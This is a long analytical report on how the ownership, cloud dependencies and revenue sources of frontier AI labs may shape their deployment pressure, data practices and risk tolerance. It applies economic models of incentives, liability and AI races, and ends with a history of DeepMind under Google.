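# Safety consequences of putting frontier AI research inside product companies

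## Who owns the frontier labs and how the owners earn money

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general ability. About a dozen companies run such a lab or are trying to build one, and their businesses have little in common. Anthropic earns its money mainly by selling access to its Claude models. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose main income is from advertising. SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells satellite internet, owns the lab that makes the Grok chatbot. These differences could affect safety in either direction, since a company might rush out a model to protect a large older business, or might be able to wait because it has large profits from elsewhere.

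In this report, "parent company" means a company that owns a lab and earns most of its money from something other than the lab's models. An embedded lab is a unit or subsidiary of such a company. A standalone lab has no parent and gets its money from investors and from sales of its own models. A cloud-tied lab governs itself but depends on a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power from its data centres) for computing power, capital or sales. OpenAI's long dependence on Microsoft is the best-known example.

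Google DeepMind is about as embedded in a product company as a lab can be. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of staff messages from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the lab's co-founder Demis Hassabis, announced that the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would report to Pichai and that Hassabis would become chair. Kavukcuoglu oversees development of the Gemini models and the Gemini app, which has more than 950 million monthly users, so one manager is responsible for both the research and a mass-market product. Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google".

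### Four ties between a lab and a larger company

People who say a lab "belongs to" a technology giant may mean any of four ties: ownership (who holds the shares and who holds the votes, which can be different people), computing power (who supplies the chips), distribution (whose products and sales channels bring the model to customers), and revenue (what the lab or its parent gets paid for). In an embedded lab, all four usually run to the same company. Anthropic is a useful case because its ties do not all run to one company.

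When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Neither stake carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the voting power on general matters. The filing also describes a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

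Anthropic's other ties to the cloud companies are much closer. It has committed to spend at least $121.3bn with Google by July 2033 and at least $110bn with Amazon by April 2036, and it owes that money whether or not it uses the machines. Sales of Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the clouds keep a fee on each sale. All three companies also sell their own models. In its prospectus, Anthropic said they "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and warned that they might put their own computing needs first.

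Anthropic's revenue looks like that of a standalone lab. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company took in $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 and had no plan to sell advertising.

These ties should be considered separately because each would affect safety differently. Amazon cannot vote to release a Claude model early, but a bill that must be paid regardless of use gives the lab a reason to keep selling, and would do so even if Amazon owned no shares. Owners without votes still have an interest in the outcome. Amazon booked $62.9bn of gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, most of it from Anthropic stock, and Google now profits both when Claude does well and when Gemini takes Claude's customers. A study that records only who owns the lab would miss most of these incentives.

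### The labs in December 2026

Twelve companies stood as follows in December 2026.

| Company or lab | Owner or main investors | Main source of revenue | Type | Change of type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders' company holds 50.1% of general votes; Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares | Sales of its own models | Cloud-tied, to several providers | None |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation has control; Microsoft held 27% in October 2025 | Subscriptions and sales of model access | Cloud-tied, less tightly than before | **Yes:** standalone, then tied to Microsoft from 2019, looser since 2025 |
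| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's holding company | Advertising | Embedded | **Yes:** standalone until 2014 |
| Meta | Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram | Advertising | Embedded | None |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | Embedded | None |
| Amazon (Nova models) | Amazon | Online retail and cloud services | Embedded | None |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX, which Elon Musk leads | Computing leases, satellite internet, launches | Embedded | **Yes:** standalone until it joined with X and then SpaceX |
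| Tesla | Public shareholders; Musk leads it | Cars | Embedded AI group | None |
| Apple | Public shareholders | Devices | Embedded AI group | None |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | Embedded | None |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng has control; Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others | Sales of model access | Standalone | **Yes:** a hedge fund paid for it until 2026 |
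| Mistral | Investors including Samsung, ASML and a European public fund | Models, computing and services for businesses | Standalone | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI have no parent company, so it is reasonable to class them as standalone labs, though that doesn't make them independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, put Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800bn. Rijo's figure for what it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft is at least $269bn, roughly a third of that total.

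SpaceX only just counts as a parent company. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56bn of the company's $14.6bn in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The segment that contains Starlink, its satellite internet service, brought in $5.25bn, and the space segment $1.77bn. The AI segment includes Grok, the social network X, and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, two of the main rivals of SpaceX's lab, so SpaceX probably still earns most of its money from things other than its own models.

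It is doubtful whether Tesla and Apple count as frontier labs, but they belong in the comparison because they put AI into cars and phones, where the business differs from a chatbot company's. Tesla might have lost its separate entry in the table if it had merged with SpaceX. Betz (2026) reported in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* that the merger talks ended in December because committees at the two companies could not agree on valuation and terms.

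Mistral, a French lab, has no parent and no dominant cloud investor, but its shareholders still have interests of their own. Manufacturers led its last two funding rounds: ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, in 2025, and Samsung in 2026. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a fund set up by the European Commission co-led the 2026 round. ASML is also one of Mistral's large customers, according to the company's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

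The labs that changed type are the most informative, because an observer can compare each one with its own past. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and from 2019 gave Microsoft extensive rights in exchange for computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI loosened that tie in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive cloud rights, though OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. By June 2026 OpenAI had filed confidential papers for a share listing, at a valuation of $852bn, but remained "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Musk's xAI, which he started in 2023, first bought X and then passed to SpaceX in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*).

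*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that until June 2026 all of DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, also founded. *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, calls High-Flyer the lab's parent company. Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into a round of about 50 billion. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, with no votes in DeepSeek and no right to sell for five years. The only exception was China's national AI investment fund, which got a vote although it invested only 1 billion yuan.

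A second round followed in October and raised $15bn, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*. The investors registered by late November included two state telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek now has many shareholders instead of a parent company, but the same person is still in charge.

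### Three outcomes and their signs

Owners might affect safety in many ways. Three outcomes are concrete enough to look for from outside: deployment pressure, data practices and risk tolerance.

Deployment pressure means commercial or competitive reasons to release a model before the lab has finished its planned safety work. Outsiders seldom see these reasons, but they can see when a lab skips a test it promised, cuts a testing period from months to days, or publishes a model card (the document that reports a model's tests, limits and risks) weeks after releasing the model. These signs are less informative about labs that promise little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine AI companies, advised DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, meaning a set of rules that link dangerous model abilities to required safeguards.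 A company without such rules cannot break them, so a lack of violations would not show that it had resisted pressure to release early.

Data practices cover what a company collects from users, what it trains on, how long it keeps the data and which of its products share it. The most telling sign is whether the company trains on a person's conversations unless that person objects. Another is whether the company's other products can use what people type into a chatbot, for instance to choose advertisements. A parent company with a search engine and a video site will almost automatically look worse on this second measure than a lab that sells one chatbot, because the lab has no other products to share data with. The training default makes for a fairer comparison, though a lab with no search histories or social media posts to draw on might, contrary to expectation, want its users' conversations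 more.

Risk tolerance is how much expected harm, to itself or to others, a company accepts in return for an expected gain. No company publishes a figure for this, but outsiders can check who has the power to stop a release and which limits a company drops once they become costly. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised labs of every type over the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its own danger thresholds to a release decision.

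Anthropic's trust looks like a stronger check than any of these because it chooses most of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust is designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Formal power is hard to assess even when the legal text is public, and nobody outside the company has seen how this arrangement would work if the trustees and founders disagreed about a launch.

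The clearest case of a dropped limit is the pause pledge, a promise in a safety framework to stop training or release if safeguards are not ready. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided theirs, and some of them pointed to what competitors might do. Two of the four have a parent company and two do not. Competition would produce this pattern because it affects all of them. The retreat alone therefore does not distinguish companies with a parent from those without, though ownership might still have made one company retreat sooner or further than another.

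### Why a dozen labs are hard to compare

Labs with and without parent companies differ in their founders, location, size and founding date. If embedded labs turned out to test less than the others, these differences could be the reason, rather than the parent companies.

Differences between founders are the most serious problem when comparing labs with different owners. A group of OpenAI employees with strong concerns about AI risk left and started Anthropic in 2021. If Anthropic now tests its models more thoroughly than Meta does, this may be because worried people chose to work at a lab of their own, and they might have tested just as thoroughly inside Meta. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than from membership itself.

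A lab's country also complicates comparisons between ownership types. The Future of Life Institute judged that the ratings of Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment, although Alibaba's lab is part of a retail and cloud giant and DeepSeek's is not. Labs with the same type of ownership can also differ greatly in size. Anthropic and Mistral both have no parent company, but Anthropic had $131bn on hand by Mowshowitz's reading, while Mistral raised €3bn in what it said was the largest round ever completed by a European technology firm. The two are unlikely to be equally able to delay a product.

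If there were thousands of labs, a researcher could limit the comparison to those that match on everything except ownership. Twelve labs are too few for this. Even if each of the four background differences has only two values (safety-minded founders or not, China or elsewhere, large or small, early or late), they produce sixteen combinations, more than the number of labs, even before counting ownership.

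Nor are the twelve rows separate cases. Musk leads both SpaceX and Tesla. Google owns one frontier lab outright and 13.4% of a competitor.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Four of them had a parent company at that date, or five if High-Flyer counts as DeepSeek's parent. In either case, if grades were unrelated to ownership and there were no ties, the chance of every company with a parent ranking below every company without one would be 1 in 126. Even with so few companies, such a split would be hard to attribute to chance. It would not show that having a parent lowers grades, however, because founders who care about safety and avoid selling their labs would produce the same split.

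Comparing the same lab before and after a change of owner avoids part of this problem, because the country stays the same and so, at first, do most of the people. It also helps that the labs moved in different directions. DeepMind and xAI moved towards a parent, DeepSeek moved away from one, and OpenAI moved towards Microsoft and then partly back. An industry-wide trend, such as fiercer competition after 2022, should push all four labs the same way, while an effect of ownership should reverse when the change in ownership does.

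But owners do not change at random moments. DeepSeek took outside money when computing costs were rising and rivals were bidding for its staff, according to 机器之心. Either pressure could speed up its releases under any owner. The purchase of xAI gave the lab a new parent and new sources of income, but Musk remained in charge of both companies. If the lab's conduct changed afterwards, that would be evidence about the effect of money and resources, but not about the effect of putting a different person in charge.

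## What economic theory predicts about a lab with a parent company

Economists developed most of the arguments about how ownership affects safety long before frontier labs existed, in papers about schoolteachers, nuclear power stations and monopolies. The arguments concern four things that may differ when a lab has a parent company: what its managers are rewarded for, how much an accident would cost the company, which existing profits a new product would replace, and how badly the company needs to beat a rival.

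### Rewards for work that a company can measure

A company that owns a lab can easily count its users, revenue and launches, but it is much harder to count the accidents that careful work prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employer who wants both easily measured and hard-to-measure work from the same person. The employer pays a wage of αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus for each unit of it and β is a fixed sum. The worker divides attention among several tasks, and an hour on any of them is equally tiring, so extra hours go to the task that pays the most per hour. A task that nobody can measure earns no bonus, so any bonus for another task draws attention away from it.

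Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a version of the critics' point. If the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the job is worth nothing to the employer without it, the best contract has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind a risky income. Workers on a fixed wage still do some work because, in the model, people like working up to a point and will split those hours as the employer asks.

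In a frontier lab, bonuses tied to user numbers or revenue would draw staff away from safety testing. If Google tied the pay of DeepMind's head to the growth of the Gemini app, the bonus would be harmful because the job also includes research, which can't be measured.

The paper isn't a case against parent companies, though, because Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why incentives inside firms are so much weaker than those of independent contractors. They attribute the difference to who owns the business. A contractor keeps any rise in the value of the business, including customers' goodwill, and so has a reason to look after it even with strong rewards for sales. An employee has no such stake and would neglect the business if sales were strongly rewarded. Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Franchisees handed over at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned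 restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay.

A research division funded by its parent company resembles a company-owned restaurant in a franchise chain. Founders who hold shares in a standalone lab are more like franchisees, with stronger reasons both to sell products and to protect the lab's reputation. By this analogy, a lab inside a parent company should face less pressure to deploy.

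An employer can also divide the work. In the model, it does best by giving hard-to-measure tasks to one person and easy-to-measure tasks to another, and paying large bonuses only to the second. For a lab, that would mean a separate safety staff on flat pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that they had exaggerated employers' freedom to split jobs, since the same worker is often responsible for both speed and quality. A lab can probably give testing to a separate team, but the decision to delay a launch because of the results is harder to separate.

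This argument's prediction depends more on how a lab rewards its people than on who owns it. Safety work should shrink wherever a lab's leaders gain more from measurable output, and a standalone lab preparing to sell shares might have this problem just as badly as a division of an advertising company. The main objection to using the argument against parent companies is that a parent that understands the problem can pay its researchers differently.

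### Companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause

A rich parent has more to lose in court, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this should matter for safety. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a firm whose assets, y, are less than L can lose only y. If it is risk-neutral and the law makes it pay for every accident it causes, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead and take too little care. For example, someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000.

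In Shavell's model, firms with very few assets take no care, and care rises with assets above that level. Poor firms also take up dangerous activities too readily. His example was an electricity company with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

A lab should therefore become more careful when a richer company buys it, especially about accidents that would bankrupt the lab but not the parent. But this effect comes from wealth, which a standalone lab can also have. Anthropic could pay for many accidents that would bankrupt Mistral. If Shavell's argument matters most, Anthropic should behave more like Google than like Mistral.

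How much a firm's wealth matters also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. This gives firms a stronger incentive to take care than a rule under which care only makes liability less likely, so some firms that could not pay for the whole harm will still take proper care. If courts judge AI harms by negligence, the gap in care between rich and poor labs should be narrower.

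A poor firm has little reason to close the gap by buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both. Such rules may shut out firms that ought to be operating. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful when insurers can observe their level of care, but can make them less careful otherwise. Insurers would probably find it difficult to judge how carefully a lab developed a frontier model.

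The most serious objection is that under company law, shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a parent is a shareholder in its subsidiary. Shavell listed "piercing the corporate veil", or holding shareholders liable for a company's wrongs, among the possible remedies for the problem he described. Without it, a parent worth trillions might risk only what it had put into the lab. The parent has no such protection if the lab is a division with no separate legal existence. The lab's legal form could therefore matter as much as its owner's wealth.

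Customers can also reward safety by paying more for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the other firms and their customers keep part of the benefit. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A parent that puts its lab's model into its own products should capture more of the benefit than a lab that only sells access, which is a modest point in favour of embedded labs. But the parent would lose that advantage if its products faced little competition.

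### Profits that a launch would replace

An established company may launch a new product late because it would take customers from the old one. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist's profit rises from P to P′, a gain of P′ − P. If the invention cuts costs far enough, the inventor, who had no profit to lose, gains all of P′. Arrow called the monopolist's existing power "a strong disincentive to further innovation". For smaller inventions the difference is smaller, but the monopolist still gains less.

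A company has less reason to release a product that would replace one it already profits from, which economists call the replacement effect. A search company that earns money from advertisements beside its results would have a reason to hold back a chatbot that answers questions without ads, while a lab with no search engine would not. The same search company has no such reason to delay a model that designs proteins, and a cloud company may gain from any model that brings in customers. The replacement effect therefore slows particular products, depending on how the parent makes money.

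A company that holds back a chatbot to protect its advertising may spend the extra months testing it or may do nothing with them, so the delay alone doesn't show that the company is being careful.

Arrow's result also rests on a strong, explicit assumption that only the monopolist can invent. He counted a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge as closer to competition. Frontier AI has many competitors, so it is much closer to that case. Once a rival launches, the established company's old profit is at risk whatever it does. The company must then compare launching with losing P to someone else, instead of with keeping P. This can give it a reason to hurry rather than delay, as it arguably did for Google after ChatGPT appeared.

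Large companies do have one advantage in Arrow's account. Nobody will insure an inventor against failure, because the insurance would weaken the inventor's reason to succeed. A corporation with many projects, each small beside its total revenue, in effect insures itself. A parent company can therefore tolerate a six-month delay to a model and fund more speculative research. Arrow was considering the risk of wasting money, and his argument is no reason to expect such a company to be more careful about harm to other people.

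### Races that any owner might join

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ only in capability, and the model has no variable for who owns them. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to finish first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

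Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n), or total safety if that number is above 1.

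This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More knowledge raises the two-team figure to two-thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or both capabilities are public. Adding teams usually raises the danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

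An owner can still enter the model indirectly, by changing the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e). A parent that merged two labs would reduce n. Google's stake in Anthropic should make e slightly lower between them than it would be without a financial tie. Small changes in enmity can matter a lot. In the two-team example without information, both teams take full precautions if e falls from 1 to 0.5.

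The most obvious objection is that these teams choose once, while real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and it becomes possible once AI capability runs ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm holds back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Openness therefore helps in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier if the firms bore some of society's losses. A parent with enough assets to pay for more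 of the harm might therefore race less, consistent with Shavell's argument.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a more pessimistic result. If a catastrophe would hurt both competitors equally, whichever of them caused it, each firm counts the same loss whether it launches or waits, so the size of the disaster deters neither. Tan's remedies are liability for the firm that launched and an agreement to share the winner's prize. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh seems to be about whether one firm's restraint can prevent the disaster. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will press ahead.

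Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of labs' haste comes from the prize for leading. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared speed rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

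The formula is more useful here than the figures. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1) × Π / (Π + NB),

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, Π the prize, and B what each lab keeps if it loses but no catastrophe happens. (This B is different from the one in the next example.) With Gan's numbers the threshold is 0.083, against 0.0025 under a common rule. A parent with a large separate business has a much larger B. If all three labs kept ten times as much, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 0.021 and the labs would go more slowly. But this only works if the parent's business would survive losing the race. If the winner's AI would also take over the parent's search engine or office software, that business is part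 of the prize, and the parent has more reason to race than a lab with nothing else to defend.

Even a careful parent company might not make the industry much safer. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves only part of the risk reduction that would result if every lab were required to slow down as much.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence from people playing such games. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development. They had no boards or lawyers, and no older business to protect, so the result supports the claim that position in a race affects safety choices but doesn't show whether ownership does.

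### One launch decision in numbers

A simple inequality puts several of these arguments together. Suppose a firm must decide whether to launch a model now or finish its safety work first. It launches early if

B > Δp × min(H + S, A).

B is the firm's gain from launching early, minus any profit the new product takes from its old ones. Δp is the added chance of an accident. H is the harm the firm would have to pay for, S is the damage to its other businesses (a recall, for example, can hurt sales of a carmaker's other models), and A is what the whole firm is worth. "Min" takes the smaller of the two amounts, because a firm cannot lose more than it has.

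The numbers below are invented.

| Case | B | Δp | H | S | A | Loss the firm counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone lab | $2bn | 2% | $200bn | $0 | $50bn | 2% × $50bn = $1bn | Launches |
| Lab with a rich parent | $2bn | 2% | $200bn | $50bn | $4tn | 2% × $250bn = $5bn | Waits |
| Same parent, with a rival threatening its core product | $8bn | 2% | $200bn | $50bn | $4tn | 2% × $250bn = $5bn | Launches |

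The standalone lab launches even though a 2% chance of $200bn in harm amounts to an expected $4bn, twice what the lab gains. It ignores most of that harm because it could never pay for it. The parent waits, mainly because it could pay. Even if it had no other businesses to damage, it would take the full $4bn into account and still wait.

The two firms disagree only when the gain from an early launch is between $1bn and $5bn. Both wait if the gain is smaller and launch if it is larger. In the third case, competition from a rival raises the parent's gain above this range, because launching now saves it $6bn of profit. Most of that money would otherwise go to the rival, so the public gains much less from the launch than the parent does.

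Putting the lab in a subsidiary could change the second case. Suppose the subsidiary were worth $50bn and courts did not hold the parent liable for claims beyond that. The parent would then count $50bn of liability and $50bn of damage to its other businesses. At a 2% chance, its expected loss would be $2bn, the same as its gain, so it would no longer have a reason to wait.

Even a very wealthy parent undercounts the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a launch adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that would do $20tn of harm. The expected harm is $20bn, but the parent can lose only its own $4tn, so it counts $4bn, a fifth of the true figure, and would launch for any gain above that. The standalone lab counts only $50m, so the parent is much more cautious than the lab but still far from cautious enough. If a rival would soon launch something equally dangerous anyway, the parent may also decide that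 its own launch adds almost nothing to the chance of disaster (Δp is close to zero).

The inequality assumes that the firm acts as a single decision-maker and weighs costs and benefits carefully. A manager whose bonus depends on B, and who will have changed jobs before any accident, would launch in every row of the table. The people who estimate Δp are also guessing, and they may want a particular answer.

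### What to look for

In economic theory, a parent company could make a lab either more or less careful. A richer parent has more to lose from an accident, but a parent threatened by rivals has more to gain from speed, and a company can be both rich and threatened. Which effect is stronger depends on facts that outsiders mostly can't see, such as how managers earn their bonuses and how much of the parent's business a rival could take.

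The arguments lead to different predictions about what companies will do, but some of the predictions overlap. Shavell's argument and Arrow's could both explain why a rich parent launches late, so the delay alone is weak evidence for either. It would be more informative to know whether the company used the time for safety tests, and whether it was just as slow with products that did not threaten its existing income.

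| Argument | Observations that would favour it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for measurable work (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Testing shrinks after a lab ties pay or promotion to users or revenue, whoever owns it. Labs with separate safety staff on flat pay keep more of their testing. | Labs with strong sales targets test as much as labs without them. |
| Ability to pay for harm (Shavell) | Care rises when a poor lab gains a rich parent, and falls when a parent moves its lab into a separate subsidiary. Rich standalone labs behave like embedded ones. | Rich and poor labs take the same care even where courts would make them pay. |
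| Replacement of old profits (Arrow) | A parent delays only the products that compete with its own, then hurries once a rival launches. | A parent is equally slow with products that threaten none of its income. |
| Racing (Armstrong and colleagues) | Labs of every type cut safety work when competition increases, and those that are behind cut most. | Labs with the same rivals and similar positions in the race differ consistently by type of owner. |

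## DeepMind inside Google from 2014 to 2026

Google has owned DeepMind since January 2014, longer than any other company has owned an acquired frontier lab. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the lab in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. For seven years after the sale, they tried to limit what Google could do with their work through conditions in the sale, then an oversight board, then a legal separation, but none of these lasted. From 2023 Google drew the lab closer to its main business, and in 2026 it decided to move one of the lab's safety teams into the department that lobbies governments.

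There is good evidence that DeepMind lost its independence, but much weaker evidence that this made its models less safe. Some DeepMind staff think Google gradually weakened the lab's safeguards.

### The conditions of the sale

Google paid about $650m, according to three people familiar with the deal. The founders feared losing their independence, but the lab had no product and needed money. They thought a rich owner would give them time for science. Ten years later, Hassabis said the sale had let them "not deal with products, do pure research".

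The founders reportedly obtained two safety conditions: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology, and a board to oversee the ethics and safety of what DeepMind built. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile of the lab's best-known ethicist, lists the military ban among the original terms. Outsiders know about both conditions from later reporting, not from the contract, so the exact wording is uncertain.

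Conditions like these are hard to enforce. The founders could refuse to sign before the sale, but afterwards they worked for Google. Anyone at DeepMind who wanted to hold Google to its promises would have had to challenge their own employer. The former shareholders, who had been the other party to the deal, had been paid and had little reason to go to court over ethics.

The oversight board failed almost at once. In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby describes a board meeting in August 2015 that achieved nothing. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind who took part, helped found OpenAI as a rival that December. People who know enough about AI to supervise a leading lab may well want to run one, which is a difficulty for any board of this kind. DeepMind later set up a research group on ethics and society, but its members worked separately from the product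 staff and had no role in building the products.

The military condition lasted longer, but by 2026 Google had agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, which Huxiu describes as contrary to the 2014 terms. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over that contract, complains that ethics promises failed under pressure. Google gave up very little by keeping the military condition while the lab was mostly teaching computers to play games, so the years Google kept it are weak evidence that it was ever a firm limit.

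### Project Mario

When Google reorganised in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car unit, Waymo, soon did. Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, refused. They argued that AI was too important to the group's strategy, and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google.

The founders kept trying, in talks called Project Mario. Mallaby describes a proposal for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If such a board decided by simple majority, a proposal would need five votes, so neither side could outvote the other without at least two of the independents. This would have seriously limited Alphabet, and the founders just as much. Its effect would have depended heavily on who chose the independents and which decisions came to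 the board.

Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's search and cloud businesses. His objection is the best evidence in DeepMind's history that its owner's business model mattered. A purely financial investor might have let the lab go at the right price, but Google had a further reason to keep control because its products needed the technology. However, Pichai's reason concerned who would get to use DeepMind's work and didn't require the lab to test its models any less.

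At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said that they planned to break away from Google. According to Mallaby, they planned to raise $5bn from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1bn of it. In 2018 Google and DeepMind got as far as a term sheet, an outline of a deal for lawyers to turn into contracts, with $15bn of funding for the lab. The talks ended in 2021, and DeepMind remained part of Google.

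A frontier lab would have spent these sums quickly. In the five years to 2024, DeepMind used more than $9.6bn of Google's capital for operating expenses, or about $1.9bn a year. At that rate, $5bn would have lasted a little over two and a half years and $15bn nearly eight. Costs then rose much further. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) puts Google's planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $205bn, almost fourteen times the $15bn in the term sheet. To stay at the frontier, an independent DeepMind would probably have needed another rich backer by the early 2020s, most likely a cloud company. It might then have become tied to that company, with a better board but many of the same commercial pressures.

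People who knew about the effort disagree about why Hassabis wanted independence. Several said he believed that only a DeepMind detached from Google's profit motive could ensure that AI was developed responsibly. Some traced it to his belief that he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Both could be true, but the first explanation implies that any owner without a profit motive would have been suitable. If the second is right, separation would mainly have moved power from Google's executives to DeepMind's founders, and the benefit for safety would have depended on the founders' judgement.

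One company in the British register may be left over from Project Mario. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a listing of company records, shows a research company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that charities often use. The company appointed a liquidator in June 2023, two months after Google merged DeepMind with another of its labs. The link to Project Mario is a guess based on the company's legal form and the timing.

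### Who paid for the research

The accounts of DeepMind's British company help to explain why its leaders had so little bargaining power. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company took in £1,325m that year and £1,527m the year before, all of it from other Alphabet companies paying for research. Other Alphabet companies directly employed all its staff, and neither of its two directors was a founder of the lab. The company relied on a written assurance from Google that it would provide enough support for the company to pay its debts for at least another twelve months.

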